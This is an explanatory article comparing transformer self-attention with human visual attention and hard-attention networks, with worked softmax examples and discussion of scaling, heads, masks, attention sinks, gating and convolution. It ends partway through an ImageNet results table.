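# How transformer attention differs from human visual attention and from hard visual attention

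## Three things called attention

In psychology, attention is how a mind or brain that cannot process every signal at once favours some over others. In machine learning, the word usually means a calculation inside the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. This calculation uses a weighted sum to combine many lists of numbers into one. A smaller line of machine-learning research, which began before the transformer existed, studies hard attention, in which a network selects one part of an image and processes only that part. Despite the shared name, what is true of one kind of attention is often not true of the others.

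### Looking for a red coat

Suppose that a friend in a red coat is standing somewhere in a crowded station.

A person searching the crowd sees sharply only at the centre of gaze, so the eyes jump several times a second to bring a new spot into focus. Colour guides many of those jumps. *Do you know what you're looking for?* (Goetz and Neider, 2026) summarises the usual account of this. In this account, the searcher holds a rough template of the target, which raises the visual system's response to matching features. Attention then goes from place to place in order of priority until the searcher finds the friend, and it may well go to a stranger's red suitcase first.

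*Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih, Heess and colleagues, 2014) describes a well-known hard-attention design. Given the photograph of the station, a network of this kind would read a glimpse, a small patch that is sharp in the middle and coarser towards the edge. It would combine that glimpse with a running summary of earlier ones and use the result to compute the coordinates of the next. After a set number of glimpses, it would output an answer, such as "red coat present". Any part of the photograph that no glimpse covered would not affect the answer.

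*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted the transformer to pictures by cutting each picture into small squares and turning every square into a list of numbers. An attention step compares each square with every square, including itself, uses the comparisons to set how much each one contributes to a blend, and adds that blend to the square's own list. It does this for all the squares at the same time, which doesn't look much like a search. One extra list, tied to no square, also takes part in the blending, and after a dozen or more rounds the network computes its answer from that list. Every square contributes something to each blend, though the coat may contribute heavily and the ceiling hardly at all.

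### Vectors and how well they match

Neural networks work on vectors, which are lists of numbers, whatever the original input. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a table learned in training gives each token its vector. Serret (2026), in *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*, lists the sizes for two relatively small open models. Llama 3 70b has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens with 8,192 numbers for each, and Gemma 3 27b has about 262,000 tokens with 5,376 numbers for each.

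Dosovitskiy and colleagues use patches of an image in place of words. Cutting a 512 by 512 pixel image into 16 by 16 pixel patches yields 1,024 patches. A learned matrix turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, and the network adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. The transformer then treats patches exactly as it treats tokens.

The dot product measures how well two vectors match. To calculate it, you multiply the vectors entry by entry and add the results. Suppose the first entry stands for colour (1 for red, −1 for green) and the second for posture (1 for upright, −1 for flat). A search vector for something red and upright is (1, 1). Its dot product with a red coat, (1, 1), is 2. With a green coat, (−1, 1), it is 0, and with a green bench, (−1, −1), it is −2.

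With this measure, large entries can make up for a poor match. An intensely red suitcase lying flat, say (4, −1), scores 3, which is higher than the coat's score. In real networks, entries rarely have such clear meanings, because training sets them and nobody assigns them to "red" or "upright".

### Layers, parameters and training

A layer is one stage of a network. It takes in vectors, typically multiplies them by matrices and applies a simple function, and outputs new vectors. The numbers in the matrices are parameters. Training sets them, and they stay fixed when the network is in use. The numbers that the network computes from a particular input are activations. Engineers commonly call parameters "weights", which is confusing here because attention weights (the coefficients that determine how much each vector contributes to a blend) are activations. Attention weights will differ when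 the same transformer processes two different photographs, even though its parameters are the same.

Training nearly always relies on gradient descent, which *Demystifying Differentiable Programming* (2018) describes compactly. Each iteration runs the network on an example whose right answer is known and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output was. It then computes the gradient, the direction of change in the parameters that would raise the loss fastest, and moves every parameter a small step the opposite way. In practice, each iteration uses a batch of examples.

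Gradient-based training needs the loss to respond smoothly to small changes in the parameters. A network is a chain of layers, each a function applied to the output of the one before, and a chain of smooth functions is itself smooth. A single step with a jump in it can break that smoothness, and picking the best-matching patch is such a step. A small change to a parameter nearly always leaves the same patch selected, so the gradient through that choice is zero and provides no signal for training. At the exact point where two patches tie, the choice switches abruptly and there is no gradient at all. In *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland*, Scardapane (2024) recalls discovering a kind of programming where "simple things, such as selecting an element, were incredibly hard", while recognising cats was easy.

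Mnih and colleagues worked around the problem with reinforcement learning, or learning from reward. Their network computes a probability distribution over glimpse locations and draws each location from it at random. Training makes the choices that led to a correct answer more probable.

### Softmax, a smooth stand-in for choosing

Transformers avoid the jump by using softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each number and divides each result by the total. Take the dot products of the red coat and the green coat from the toy case, 2 and 0. Then e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the total is 8.39, and the shares come to 0.88 and 0.12. (A real transformer rescales its dot products first, and the rescaled number is the score.)

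Only the gap between the two numbers matters, so 12 and 10 would give the same shares as 2 and 0. A wider gap makes the shares more unequal. For example, 4 and 0 give 0.98 and 0.02. But no finite gap makes the smaller share exactly zero, so the ceiling of the station still has a small influence.

*Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) describes two versions of an image-captioning network that differ in how they use the shares. Both give each location in the image a positive share, with the shares adding up to one. The soft version uses them as proportions in a blend, so with the shares above, the next stage would receive 88 per cent of one vector plus 12 per cent of the other. The hard version uses them as probabilities and draws a single location. On average, it would pass on the first vector unchanged 88 times in 100 and the second 12 times in 100, discarding the other each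 time. The soft version is differentiable throughout and can be trained by ordinary gradient descent, whereas the hard version needs a reward-based method similar to the one Mnih and colleagues used.

### Two older designs: recurrence and convolution

A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time. At each step, it computes a new vector, its state, from the previous state and the new item. The running summary in the glimpse network is a state of this kind. Recurrence gives a network a memory of earlier items, but it is slow because each step cannot begin until the previous one has finished. This was a main reason why *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, dropped recurrence and had each layer process all positions in parallel.

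A convolution slides a small filter over the input and takes a dot product at each position. If a row of pixels has brightness 5, 5, 9, 9 and the filter is (−1, 1), the three positions give 0, 4 and 0, and the 4 marks the edge between dark and light. Training sets the numbers in the filter, which then stay the same for every image and position. Each output depends only on the few pixels under the filter, whereas a single attention step in a transformer can connect opposite corners of a picture. Convolutional networks were the standard tool for images when Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried using a transformer instead.

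### What a neuron signals

The closest biological counterpart to an activation is a neuron's firing rate, the number of brief electrical pulses it sends per second. A neuron in the visual system responds only to what appears in one region of the visual field, its receptive field, and responds more to some features there than to others.

Woodman (2026), in *Visual attention*, gives the example of a neuron in V4, a middle stage of the primate visual system, that fires fast for a red vertical bar and slowly for a green horizontal one. Its receptive field is about 5 degrees wide, roughly the width of three fingers held at arm's length, so several objects can fit inside it in a crowded scene. Recordings from macaque monkeys show that when both bars appear in the field and the animal attends to neither, the neuron fires at about the average of its rates for each bar alone. The signal it sends to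 later neurons therefore does not identify which features are present. Woodman gives this ambiguity as one source of the limits on how much a person can see at once, which are central to how psychologists define attention.

### Definitions, and five questions

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James wrote that everyone knows what attention is. He described it as the mind taking possession of one of several possible objects or trains of thought, which he said implies "withdrawal from some things in order to deal effectively with others". This withdrawal can be partial, since James allowed for every degree between concentration on a single object and a completely scattered state.

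Woodman calls this definition both misleading and accurate. The claim that everyone knows what attention is misleads, because it invites researchers to assume that their own sense of the word is the scientific one. The part about selection accurately describes what most laboratories study. *From generative AI to the brain* (2025) still describes the definition of attention as sometimes controversial in psychology and neuroscience, and sets the question aside.

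Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, proposes a working definition of attention that is meant to apply across the fields, as "the flexible control of limited computational resources". Unlike James's definition, it centres on scarcity and doesn't mention mind or vividness. This makes it much more useful for judging machines, because one can ask which resource is limited and what controls its use without first settling the separate dispute over whether a neural network has a mind. Vaswani and colleagues define an attention function purely as a weighted sum whose weights come from comparing vectors. Their definition doesn't require a limited resource, so an operation could meet it and still fail Lindsay's.

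Five questions follow from these definitions, and they serve to compare the three operations.

1. What does the operation weight or choose? People can favour a place, a feature such as redness, or a whole object. A transformer weights vectors. The glimpse network chooses where to read next, before it has processed anything there, while the hard version of the captioning network chooses among vectors that an earlier stage has already computed from the entire image. Only the glimpse network saves itself the work of processing the rest.

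2. What sets the weights or the choice? For a person it may be a goal, such as finding the friend (top-down control), or something conspicuous in the scene, such as a flashing light (bottom-up control). In a network it is some mixture of learned parameters, the current input and, if the network is recurrent, its state.

3. Is anything left out? Softmax shrinks a contribution without removing it. A glimpse removes everything outside its borders. Human vision is harder to place, and James's own wording leaves room for either.

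4. Is capacity limited, and does attention relieve the limit? The glimpse network's computation does not have to grow with the size of the image. A transformer that compares each of 1,024 patches with all 1,024 makes about a million comparisons in a single attention operation, and doubling the number of patches quadruples that figure. Here attention adds to the bill.

5. Does the process unfold in time? Glimpses come one after another, and so do eye movements. In laboratory searches for a target defined by two features together, such as a red vertical bar, each additional object costs a person 10 to 50 milliseconds, by the estimates that Woodman reports. Within one layer a transformer handles all the positions it is given at once. Its layers do run in sequence, though, and a language model produces its text one token at a time, so the answer for transformers depends on which of these counts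 as a step.

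## The transformer's attention formula, step by step

Vaswani and colleagues define the transformer's attention operation in a single line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V are matrices whose rows are the queries, keys and values, respectively, with one row for each token or image patch. Each query and each key has d_k entries. QKᵀ is a table of the dot products of every query with every key. Softmax turns each row of the table into weights that add up to one, and multiplying by V uses those weights to take a weighted average of the values.

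### Queries, keys and values

A token's vector has three jobs in this calculation, and the network makes a separate version of it for each job. If x_i is the vector of token i, the three versions are

q_i = x_i W_Q,  k_i = x_i W_K,  v_i = x_i W_V

where W_Q, W_K and W_V are learned matrices. To update token i, the network compares its query with the keys of all the tokens, and then blends their values. Having separate versions means that a token can match on one property and pass on another. In "the coat was red", for example, the query from "red" might match keys that nouns tend to have, while the value from "coat" carries something about clothing.

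In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. The 2017 model was built for translation and also used cross-attention, where the queries come from the translation so far and the keys and values come from the source sentence.

For a single query, the calculation has three steps:

1. Compute a score for each token j: s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_k.
2. Apply softmax to get the attention weights: a_ij = exp(s_ij) / (the sum of exp(s_im) over all tokens m).
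3. Add up the weighted values: y_i = the sum of a_ij v_j over all tokens j.

Training sets the three projection matrices and a fourth matrix that acts on the output. The dot product, division, softmax and sum have no parameters. The network computes everything else afresh for each input, including the attention weights. In the 2017 base model, where token vectors have 512 entries, the four matrices have about a million parameters in total, regardless of the text's length. The number of attention weights grows with the square of that length.

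### A worked example with three items

Take d_k = 4, a query of (1, 0, 1, 0), and three items with the following keys and values.

| Item | Key | Dot product | Score | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 10) |
| 3 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (10, 10) |

The square root of 4 is 2, so each score is half the dot product. The exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the attention weights. The first entry of the output is 0.665 × 10 + 0.245 × 0 + 0.090 × 10, or 7.55. The same calculation gives 3.35 for the second entry, so the output is (7.55, 3.35). This is closest to the value of item 1 but includes some of the other two values.

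Without the division by 2, the attention weights would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the output would be (8.83, 1.33). The items would rank in the same order, but the blend would be much closer to selecting item 1 alone.

### Why divide by the square root of d_k?

In a footnote, Vaswani and colleagues assume that the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) The dot product multiplies each entry of the query by the matching entry of the key and adds up the d_k products. Each product has mean 0 × 0 = 0, so its variance is the mean of its square. That equals the mean square of the query's entry times the mean square of the key's entry, or 1 × 1 = 1. Variances of independent terms add, so the dot product has variance d_k and a typical size of √d_k, which is 8 when d_k = 64. Dividing by √d_k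 brings the variance back to 1 for any d_k.

Large scores are a problem for training because softmax flattens out at the extremes. If an item has attention weight a, the rate at which a changes with the item's own score is a(1 − a). This is at most 0.25, when a is one half, and falls towards zero as a approaches 0 or 1. Suppose that there are two items and d_k = 64. Their raw dot products will typically differ by about 11.3, which gives attention weights of 0.99999 and 0.00001 and a rate of about 0.00001. If the wrong item came out on top, there would be almost no gradient to correct it. Scaling cuts the gap to 1.41, the weights become 0.80 and 0.20, and the rate rises to 0.16. The division also shrinks the gradient by a factor of 8 on its way back to the dot product, but what is left is still about 1,600 times larger than before. (At d_k = 4 the two effects roughly cancel, so the worked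 example shows how scaling changes the weights but not why it helps training.)

Vaswani and colleagues only "suspect" that this is why unscaled dot products do badly when d_k is large. Their assumption of independent entries also fits an untrained network better than a trained one, since training can make queries and keys grow until the scores are huge despite the scaling. Some recent models therefore add a second safeguard. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes rescaling every query and key to a standard size before comparing them, to keep the scores from growing too large. *ArchSpace* (2026) lists a similar step in OLMo3, another recent model.

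### An older way to score a match

Three years before the transformer, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, used the same softmax and weighted sum with a different score. Their system was a pair of recurrent networks, one reading the source sentence and the other writing the translation. Before each new word, it compared the writing network's state s with the vector h of every source word:

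score = vᵀ tanh(W s + U h)

Here W and U are learned matrices, v is a learned vector (unrelated to the values above), and tanh is a function that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The name "additive" comes from the sum inside the brackets. Because of tanh, the score can never exceed the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, however large s and h become. Training began with v set to zero, so every source word started with the same attention weight.

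Bahdanau and colleagues interpret each attention weight as the probability that the next target word translates a given source word, so the weighted sum is an average over possible alignments. They give an example where blending source words works better than picking one. To translate "the man" into French as "l'homme", the network needs both English words at the first step, because the choice between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" depends on the noun.

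The additive score runs a small neural network for every pair of words. Dot products for all the pairs come out of one matrix multiplication, which computers do very fast. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that the two take about the same amount of computation in theory, but that dot products are much faster and use less memory in practice. They cite earlier results in which the two performed similarly for small d_k, but the additive score did better than the unscaled dot product for large d_k. They also found that cutting d_k from 64 to 16 in their own model lowered its BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 25.8 to 25.1. They took this to suggest that something more sophisticated than a dot product might work better. Even so, DeepSeek-V4 still uses the dot product.

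### Heads

With one set of attention weights, each token gets a single weighted average of the value vectors. A verb may need information from both its subject and its object, and averaging the two makes them harder to tell apart. Transformers therefore run several attention heads in parallel, each with its own W_Q, W_K and W_V.

The 2017 base model has eight heads in each attention layer. Each head projects the 512-entry vectors down to queries, keys and values of 64 entries, and runs the whole formula on them. The network joins the eight outputs end to end, which gives 512 entries again, and multiplies the result by the fourth learned matrix, W_O, to mix them. Each head is an eighth of the full width, so the total computation is about the same as for one head of size 512. In a comparison by Vaswani and colleagues, one full-width head scored 0.9 BLEU lower than eight heads, and 32 heads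 of size 16 also did slightly worse. In one of their example sentences, several heads in the fifth layer link the verb "making" to the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase.

Newer models often let several query heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory when generating text. The largest Qwen3.5 configuration that *ArchSpace* lists has 16 query heads but only two sets of keys and values in its full-attention layers.

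### Masks and positions

A language model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. During training, a transformer makes these predictions for all positions in a text at once, so it could copy the next token instead of predicting it. A mask prevents this by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity before softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so those tokens get an attention weight of exactly zero. If a mask hid item 3 in the worked example, the other two weights would become 0.731 and 0.269, and the output would be (7.31, 2.69).

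Apart from the mask, nothing in the formula depends on order. Reordering the three items in the example would leave the output unchanged, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. An unmasked transformer with no other information about word order would therefore compute the same vector for "dog" in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

Vaswani and colleagues fixed this by adding a second vector to each token's vector. The second vector's entries are sines and cosines of different frequencies, evaluated at the token's position. Learned position vectors worked almost equally well. Many current models instead use rotary position embedding, which rotates pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle proportional to position. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on how far apart their tokens are. DeepSeek-V4 rotates only the last 64 entries.

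A mask by itself reveals some order, since the first token can draw only on itself and the tenth can draw on ten tokens. This may partly explain why removing position information sometimes has little visible effect. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, the Qwen Team (2026) tested this in a model where only one layer in four uses full attention. The other layers are recurrent, so they process tokens in order anyway. Removing the information made little difference during the main phase of training. After the later phases, though, the version without it was much more likely to generate text endlessly, and the team kept the rotary embedding.

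### What follows from taking an average

The attention weights are positive and add up to one, so a head's output is a weighted average of the values and cannot fall outside their range. In the worked example, the three values are the corners of a triangle and every possible output lies inside it, so no query could produce (12, 5) or (0, 0). This limit applies only to the head's output, which the matrix W_O and later layers can move elsewhere.

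Averaging also loses detail. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge that it reduces "effective resolution" and use multiple heads to counteract this. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, also points out that a value vector usually carries information about many features, most of them irrelevant to any one head, and that a weighted average passes on the irrelevant information along with the rest. A head can give a token less weight, but it cannot select only the useful part of that token's value vector.

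Softmax also gives every unmasked item some weight, although a computer may round a tiny weight to zero. Small weights add up when there are many of them. If one item scores 5 and 10,000 others score 0, the best match receives only 1.5 per cent of the total weight. Later designs concentrate the weight on the highest scores or keep only the top few.

The third consequence is that the weights add up to one even when no item is relevant. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of −50, −51 and −52 produce exactly the same blend as 2, 1 and 0. Low scores for every item therefore cannot make the output small. A head with nothing useful to add for a particular token will still add something, unless training produces a workaround.

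### Attention sinks

During training, a head can learn to put its unneeded weight on a fixed token, which researchers call an attention sink. This is usually the first token in the text, which the mask leaves visible from every position. According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), the sink token's value vector is close to zero, so the weight it receives adds almost nothing to the output.

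If the worked example had a fourth item with a score of 6 and a value of (0, 0), that item would get 97 per cent of the weight, because the exponential of 6 is about 403. The output would shrink from (7.55, 3.35) to (0.20, 0.09). The head would therefore contribute almost nothing, even though its weights would still add up to one.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, describes heads from real models that seem to work like this. One head in the language model Gemma 7B activates at apostrophes and otherwise puts its weight on the marker at the start of the text. Another head, in Llama 2 7B, has varied attention patterns on computer code but attends to the first token when the input is Wikipedia text.

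Ran-Milo also proves that softmax attention can solve one task of this kind only by putting nearly all its weight on an opening marker at some positions. The input is the marker followed by ordinary tokens, with a special trigger token somewhere among them. At the trigger, the network must output the average of the tokens so far, leaving out the marker. Everywhere else, it must output zero. The proof for a one-layer network goes roughly as follows. If a sizeable share of the weight fell on ordinary tokens at a position other than the trigger, the value matrix would have to turn those tokens into nearly zero vectors to keep the output close to zero. But the network needs their content to compute the average at the trigger. So as the error approaches zero, the weight on the marker must approach one at every position except the trigger. For deeper networks, the guarantee is weaker and covers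 at least one layer at one position.

The same task needs no sink if ReLU replaces softmax. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the weights don't have to add up to one and can all be zero. Ran-Milo trained small networks on the task and, as the theory predicts, found strong sinks with softmax and none with ReLU. This is good evidence that the sum-to-one rule causes sinks, at least in heads that are idle most of the time. Not every sink is necessarily an off switch, and Wang cites work that distinguishes sinks of this kind from others that broadcast information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports sinks in vision transformers and in BERT, an older language model, as well as in today's large language models.

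### Giving heads an off switch

If sinks are a makeshift off switch, a purpose-built one should make them unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this idea at the Chinese company Alibaba, whose Qwen team develops the Qwen models. Their best design multiplies the output of each head by a gate:

gated output = y_i ⊙ sigmoid(x_i W_G)

Here y_i is the head's usual output for token i, x_i is that token's vector, W_G is a new learned matrix, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The sigmoid function turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. The attention weights still add up to one, but gates near zero shrink the head's output to almost nothing. Each head has its own gates, which depend on the token being updated, not on the tokens that supply the values.

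The team compared more than 30 variants on models of two sizes. The larger models have 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of which are active for each token, and the smaller ones have 1.7 billion. The table gives results for the larger models after training on 400 billion tokens. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 6 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

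| Variant | Perplexity | Attention weight on first token |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| Gate on each entry of each head's output | 5.761 | 4.8% |
| One gate per head | 5.792 | 7.3% |
| Same gates for all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% |
| Gate on the values, before blending | 5.820 | 29.7% |
| Gate on each entry, limited to 0.5–1 | 5.900 | 45.1% |

Without a gate, the first token received nearly half of all attention weight. The best gate cut its share to about a twentieth of the total and raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.79 to 60.82. It slowed the model by less than 2 per cent. It added 201 million parameters, but adding the same number through extra query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. Using one gate per head adds just 1.6 million parameters and works nearly as well as the best gate.

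Removing the sink cannot fully explain the improvement. The gate limited to 0.5–1 can never switch a head off and leaves the sink almost unchanged, yet it produces nearly half of the gain in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute this part to non-linearity. In the standard design, the value matrix and W_O have only a weighted sum between them, so for each head they act as one simpler matrix. A gate between them lets the layer compute more kinds of function. They attribute the rest of the gain to sparsity, since the average gate value in the best version is only 0.116, which removes most of the heads' output.

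The sink also seems to do little harm at ordinary text lengths. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, the gated and ungated models scored 79.77 and 79.50 at 32,000 tokens, their training length. After both were extended to handle longer texts, the gated model scored 58.82 at 128,000 tokens and the ungated model scored 31.65. Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that sinks adapt badly to this extension.

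Two later studies support parts of this account. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) compared matched models with 2.8 billion parameters and found that gating the output cut the weight on the first token about 13-fold. Wang tried to separate the benefit of switching a head off from that of filtering out irrelevant content in the values. In models with 10 million parameters, nearly all of the gain came from switching heads off. At 350 million, the two contributed about equally, but there were only three training runs per variant, and the estimated benefit of switching heads off was barely larger than its standard error.

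A simpler off switch, which OpenAI used in its gpt-oss models, adds one learned number per head to the softmax calculation. This number, the sink logit b, acts as the score of an imaginary item whose value is zero:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(b) + the sum of exp(s_im) over all tokens m)

The weights on real tokens can now add up to anything between 0 and 1. With b = 6 in the worked example, the output would again be (0.20, 0.09), but no token would have to serve as the sink. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that adding a sink logit is the same as multiplying the ordinary attention weights by a sigmoid gate, so the two fixes are closely related, but different information controls them. A sink logit closes the head when all the scores are low compared with b, so the absolute size of the scores matters again to some extent. The Qwen gate has its own matrix and can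 close a head however good the matches are.

Both techniques appear in models from 2026, though some models use neither. DeepSeek-AI gives each head of DeepSeek-V4 a sink logit, which it says allows the head's total attention to be close to 0. The Qwen Team kept the output gate in the layers of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that still use softmax attention. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of open models, also lists gated attention in the Marin project's 535-billion-parameter base model. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a test of the sink logit in which the first token remained the main sink in some heads and perplexity did not clearly improve, and the final design omits the sink logit.

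### The same formula in statistics

Without its learned matrices, the attention formula is close to Nadaraya–Watson kernel regression, a statistical method that Nadaraya and Watson published separately in 1964. To estimate the price of your house from recent sales, the method averages all the known prices, giving more weight to houses that resemble yours. With the most common weighting, the Gaussian kernel, a house that differs from yours by a distance D gets a weight proportional to exp(−D² / 2σ²). The bandwidth σ sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance.

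To see the connection, let the query be your house, the keys be the houses sold and the values be their prices. The squared distance between a query q and a key k is

|q − k|² = |q|² + |k|² − 2 q·k

where |q|² is the dot product of q with itself. If σ² = √d_k, the Gaussian weight becomes exp(q·k / √d_k) multiplied by one factor that depends only on |q| and another that depends only on |k|. The first is the same for every item, so it cancels when the weights are divided by their total. If all the keys have the same length |k|, the second cancels too, and what is left is exactly softmax attention. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) derives the same result for queries and keys of standard length.

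When the keys differ in length, the two methods can rank different items first. In the worked example, the squared distances from the query to the three keys are 2, 1 and 4, so item 2 is the closest. A Gaussian kernel with the matching bandwidth gives the items weights of 0.346, 0.444 and 0.210, so it ranks item 2 first. Attention ranks item 1 first because its key is longer, just as the very red suitcase outscored the coat. Models that rescale their keys, such as DeepSeek-V4, are closer to the textbook method. *Test-time regression* (2025) classes softmax attention with rescaled queries and keys as "locally constant" regression. The output is the single vector that fits the values with the least squared error, where values count for more if their keys are closer to the query.

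*Dive into Deep Learning*, a textbook, calls the 1964 method "an early precursor" of current attention mechanisms and notes that it needs little or no training. Training is the main difference between the two. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out that the older method measures similarity by plain geometric distance, whereas attention learns its measure of similarity. In a transformer, the dot product of a query and a key equals x_i W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ, so the two learned matrices together define the similarity. Unlike a distance, this similarity can be asymmetric. For example, a pronoun's query can match a noun's key strongly while the noun's query matches the pronoun's key weakly.

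The kernel also explains why every item receives at least a small positive weight, since a Gaussian curve never reaches zero. Statisticians have long used other kernels that reach zero at a fixed distance, and *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* shows that these correspond to forms of attention that give some items zero weight.

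## Attention compared with convolution

Engineers sometimes describe transformer attention as "convolution with input-dependent weights". Both operations compute weighted sums, so one formula can cover them. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attentive Convolution*, write it roughly like this:

y_i = the sum of c_ij T(x_j) over all positions j in N(i)

Here x_j is the vector at position j, and T is a transformation that is the same for every position. N(i) is the set of positions that contribute to output i, and the coefficient c_ij sets how much position j contributes. In self-attention, T multiplies x_j by the value matrix, c_ij is the attention weight, and N(i) contains every position the mask allows.

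In a convolution, N(i) is a small window around position i. The coefficients are the numbers in the filter's kernel (a different use of the word from the Gaussian kernel in statistics). Each coefficient belongs to an offset, such as "one place to the left", and the convolution applies the same kernel at every position.

### Four points of comparison

A channel is the set of values that one entry of the vectors takes across all positions. A colour photograph has three channels (red, green and blue), and the later layers of a network often have hundreds. A depth-wise convolution applies a separate kernel to each channel without mixing channels. An ordinary convolution mixes them, so its coefficient for each offset is a matrix instead of one number per channel.

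| Operation | Positions included | Source of the coefficients | Do channels share them? | How position enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | Small window | Parameters | No | Each offset has its own matrix |
| Depth-wise convolution | Small window | Parameters | No | Each offset has its own coefficient |
| Dynamic convolution | Small window | Computed from the input | Often, in groups | Each offset has its own coefficient |
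| Self-attention | All visible positions | Computed by comparing queries with keys | Yes, within a head | Through added position information or a mask |

Sharing kernels between channels greatly reduces the number of parameters in a convolution. *Pay Less Attention with Lightweight and Dynamic Convolutions* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2019) gives figures for a window of seven words and vectors with 1,024 entries. An ordinary convolution needs 7,340,032 parameters, a depth-wise one needs 7,168, and one in which each group of 64 channels shares a kernel needs 112.

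The three items from the worked example show the other differences. If they are placed in a row, a convolution with the kernel (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) for both channels gives (5, 7.5) at the middle position. A convolution has no query, so changing the query does not affect this output. Attention gave (7.55, 3.35) for the query (1, 0, 1, 0). For the query (0, 2, 0, 2), the scores are 0, 1 and 2, the attention weights are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, and the output is about (7.55, 9.10).

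Swapping items 1 and 2 changes the convolution's output from (5, 7.5) to (7.5, 5), because the coefficient 0.5 applies to the middle place, whichever item is there. With the query held at (1, 0, 1, 0), attention still outputs (7.55, 3.35), because each attention weight moves with its item.

The transformation T matters less to the comparison. *On the Integration of Self-Attention and Convolution* (2021) points out that both operations begin by multiplying the vector at each position by learned matrices. The two operations differ in how they combine the results.

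### Coefficients from one position or from pairs

A dynamic convolution computes its kernel from the input. In the version that Wu and colleagues designed for text, the kernel at position i depends only on the vector at position i:

kernel at i = softmax(x_i W)

W is a learned matrix that produces one number for each offset in the window. Each group of channels has its own W.

Suppose the middle item's vector produces the numbers 0, 1 and 2. Softmax turns them into 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, so the output is (7.55, 9.10), the same as for attention with the query (0, 2, 0, 2). If the key of item 3 then changes to (0, 0, 0, 0) but its value stays the same, the attention scores become 0, 1 and 0, which give weights of 0.212, 0.576 and 0.212 and an output of (4.24, 7.88). The dynamic convolution still outputs (7.55, 9.10), because its coefficients don't depend on item 3.

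In the station photograph, a dynamic convolution of this kind could raise the coefficient for the square two places to the left, but it could not do so in response to a red coat in that square. Attention can respond to the coat because it compares the current square with each of the others. These comparisons also make attention require a lot of computation on long inputs, whereas the computation for a dynamic convolution grows only in proportion to the length.

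Wu and colleagues replaced self-attention with dynamic convolution throughout a large translation model. On a standard English–German test it scored 29.7 BLEU, a record at the time, against 29.3 for their self-attention baseline. The original transformer had scored 28.4. A second comparison, on validation data, averages three training runs per design:

| Design | BLEU | Sentences per second |
|---|---|---|
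| Self-attention | 26.9 | 52.1 |
| Self-attention limited to windows | 26.9 | 54.9 |
| Ordinary convolution, three words wide | 25.9 | 68.1 |
| Depth-wise convolution with shared, softmax-normalised kernels | 26.6 | 63.6 |
| Dynamic convolution | 26.9 | 62.6 |

Convolution initially scored one point below self-attention. Changes unrelated to the input, including wider windows in the higher layers and randomly dropping coefficients during training, closed 0.7 points of that gap. Making the kernel depend on the input closed the remaining 0.3, only slightly more than the typical variation of 0.2 between runs of the same design.

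This is good evidence that models can handle short texts without comparing every pair of words in a sentence. But the model still had cross-attention, so it could compare each word of the translation with the source words to find the relevant ones. The inputs were also short. Dynamic convolution again did slightly better than self-attention in a separate test on summarising news, but the articles were cut to 400 tokens. Language models have not dropped attention since this 2019 result, and even the mostly recurrent Qwen design keeps some layers of full attention.

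### The same comparison in images

Han, Fan and colleagues (2021) compared attention and convolution more closely on images in *On the Connection between Local Attention and Dynamic Depth-wise Convolution*. They started from the Swin Transformer, which divides a picture into small windows and runs attention separately inside each one, so its attention covers a small area, as convolution does. They then replaced the attention with depth-wise convolutions of the same window size and kept the overall structure and training settings.

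The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test in which a network sorts photographs into 1,000 classes.

| Source of the coefficients | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing pairs of positions (local attention) | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| Parameters, separate for each place in each window | 80.3% | 82.2% |
| Parameters, same kernel everywhere (depth-wise convolution) | 81.3% | 83.2% |
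| A summary of the whole image | 81.9% | 83.2% |
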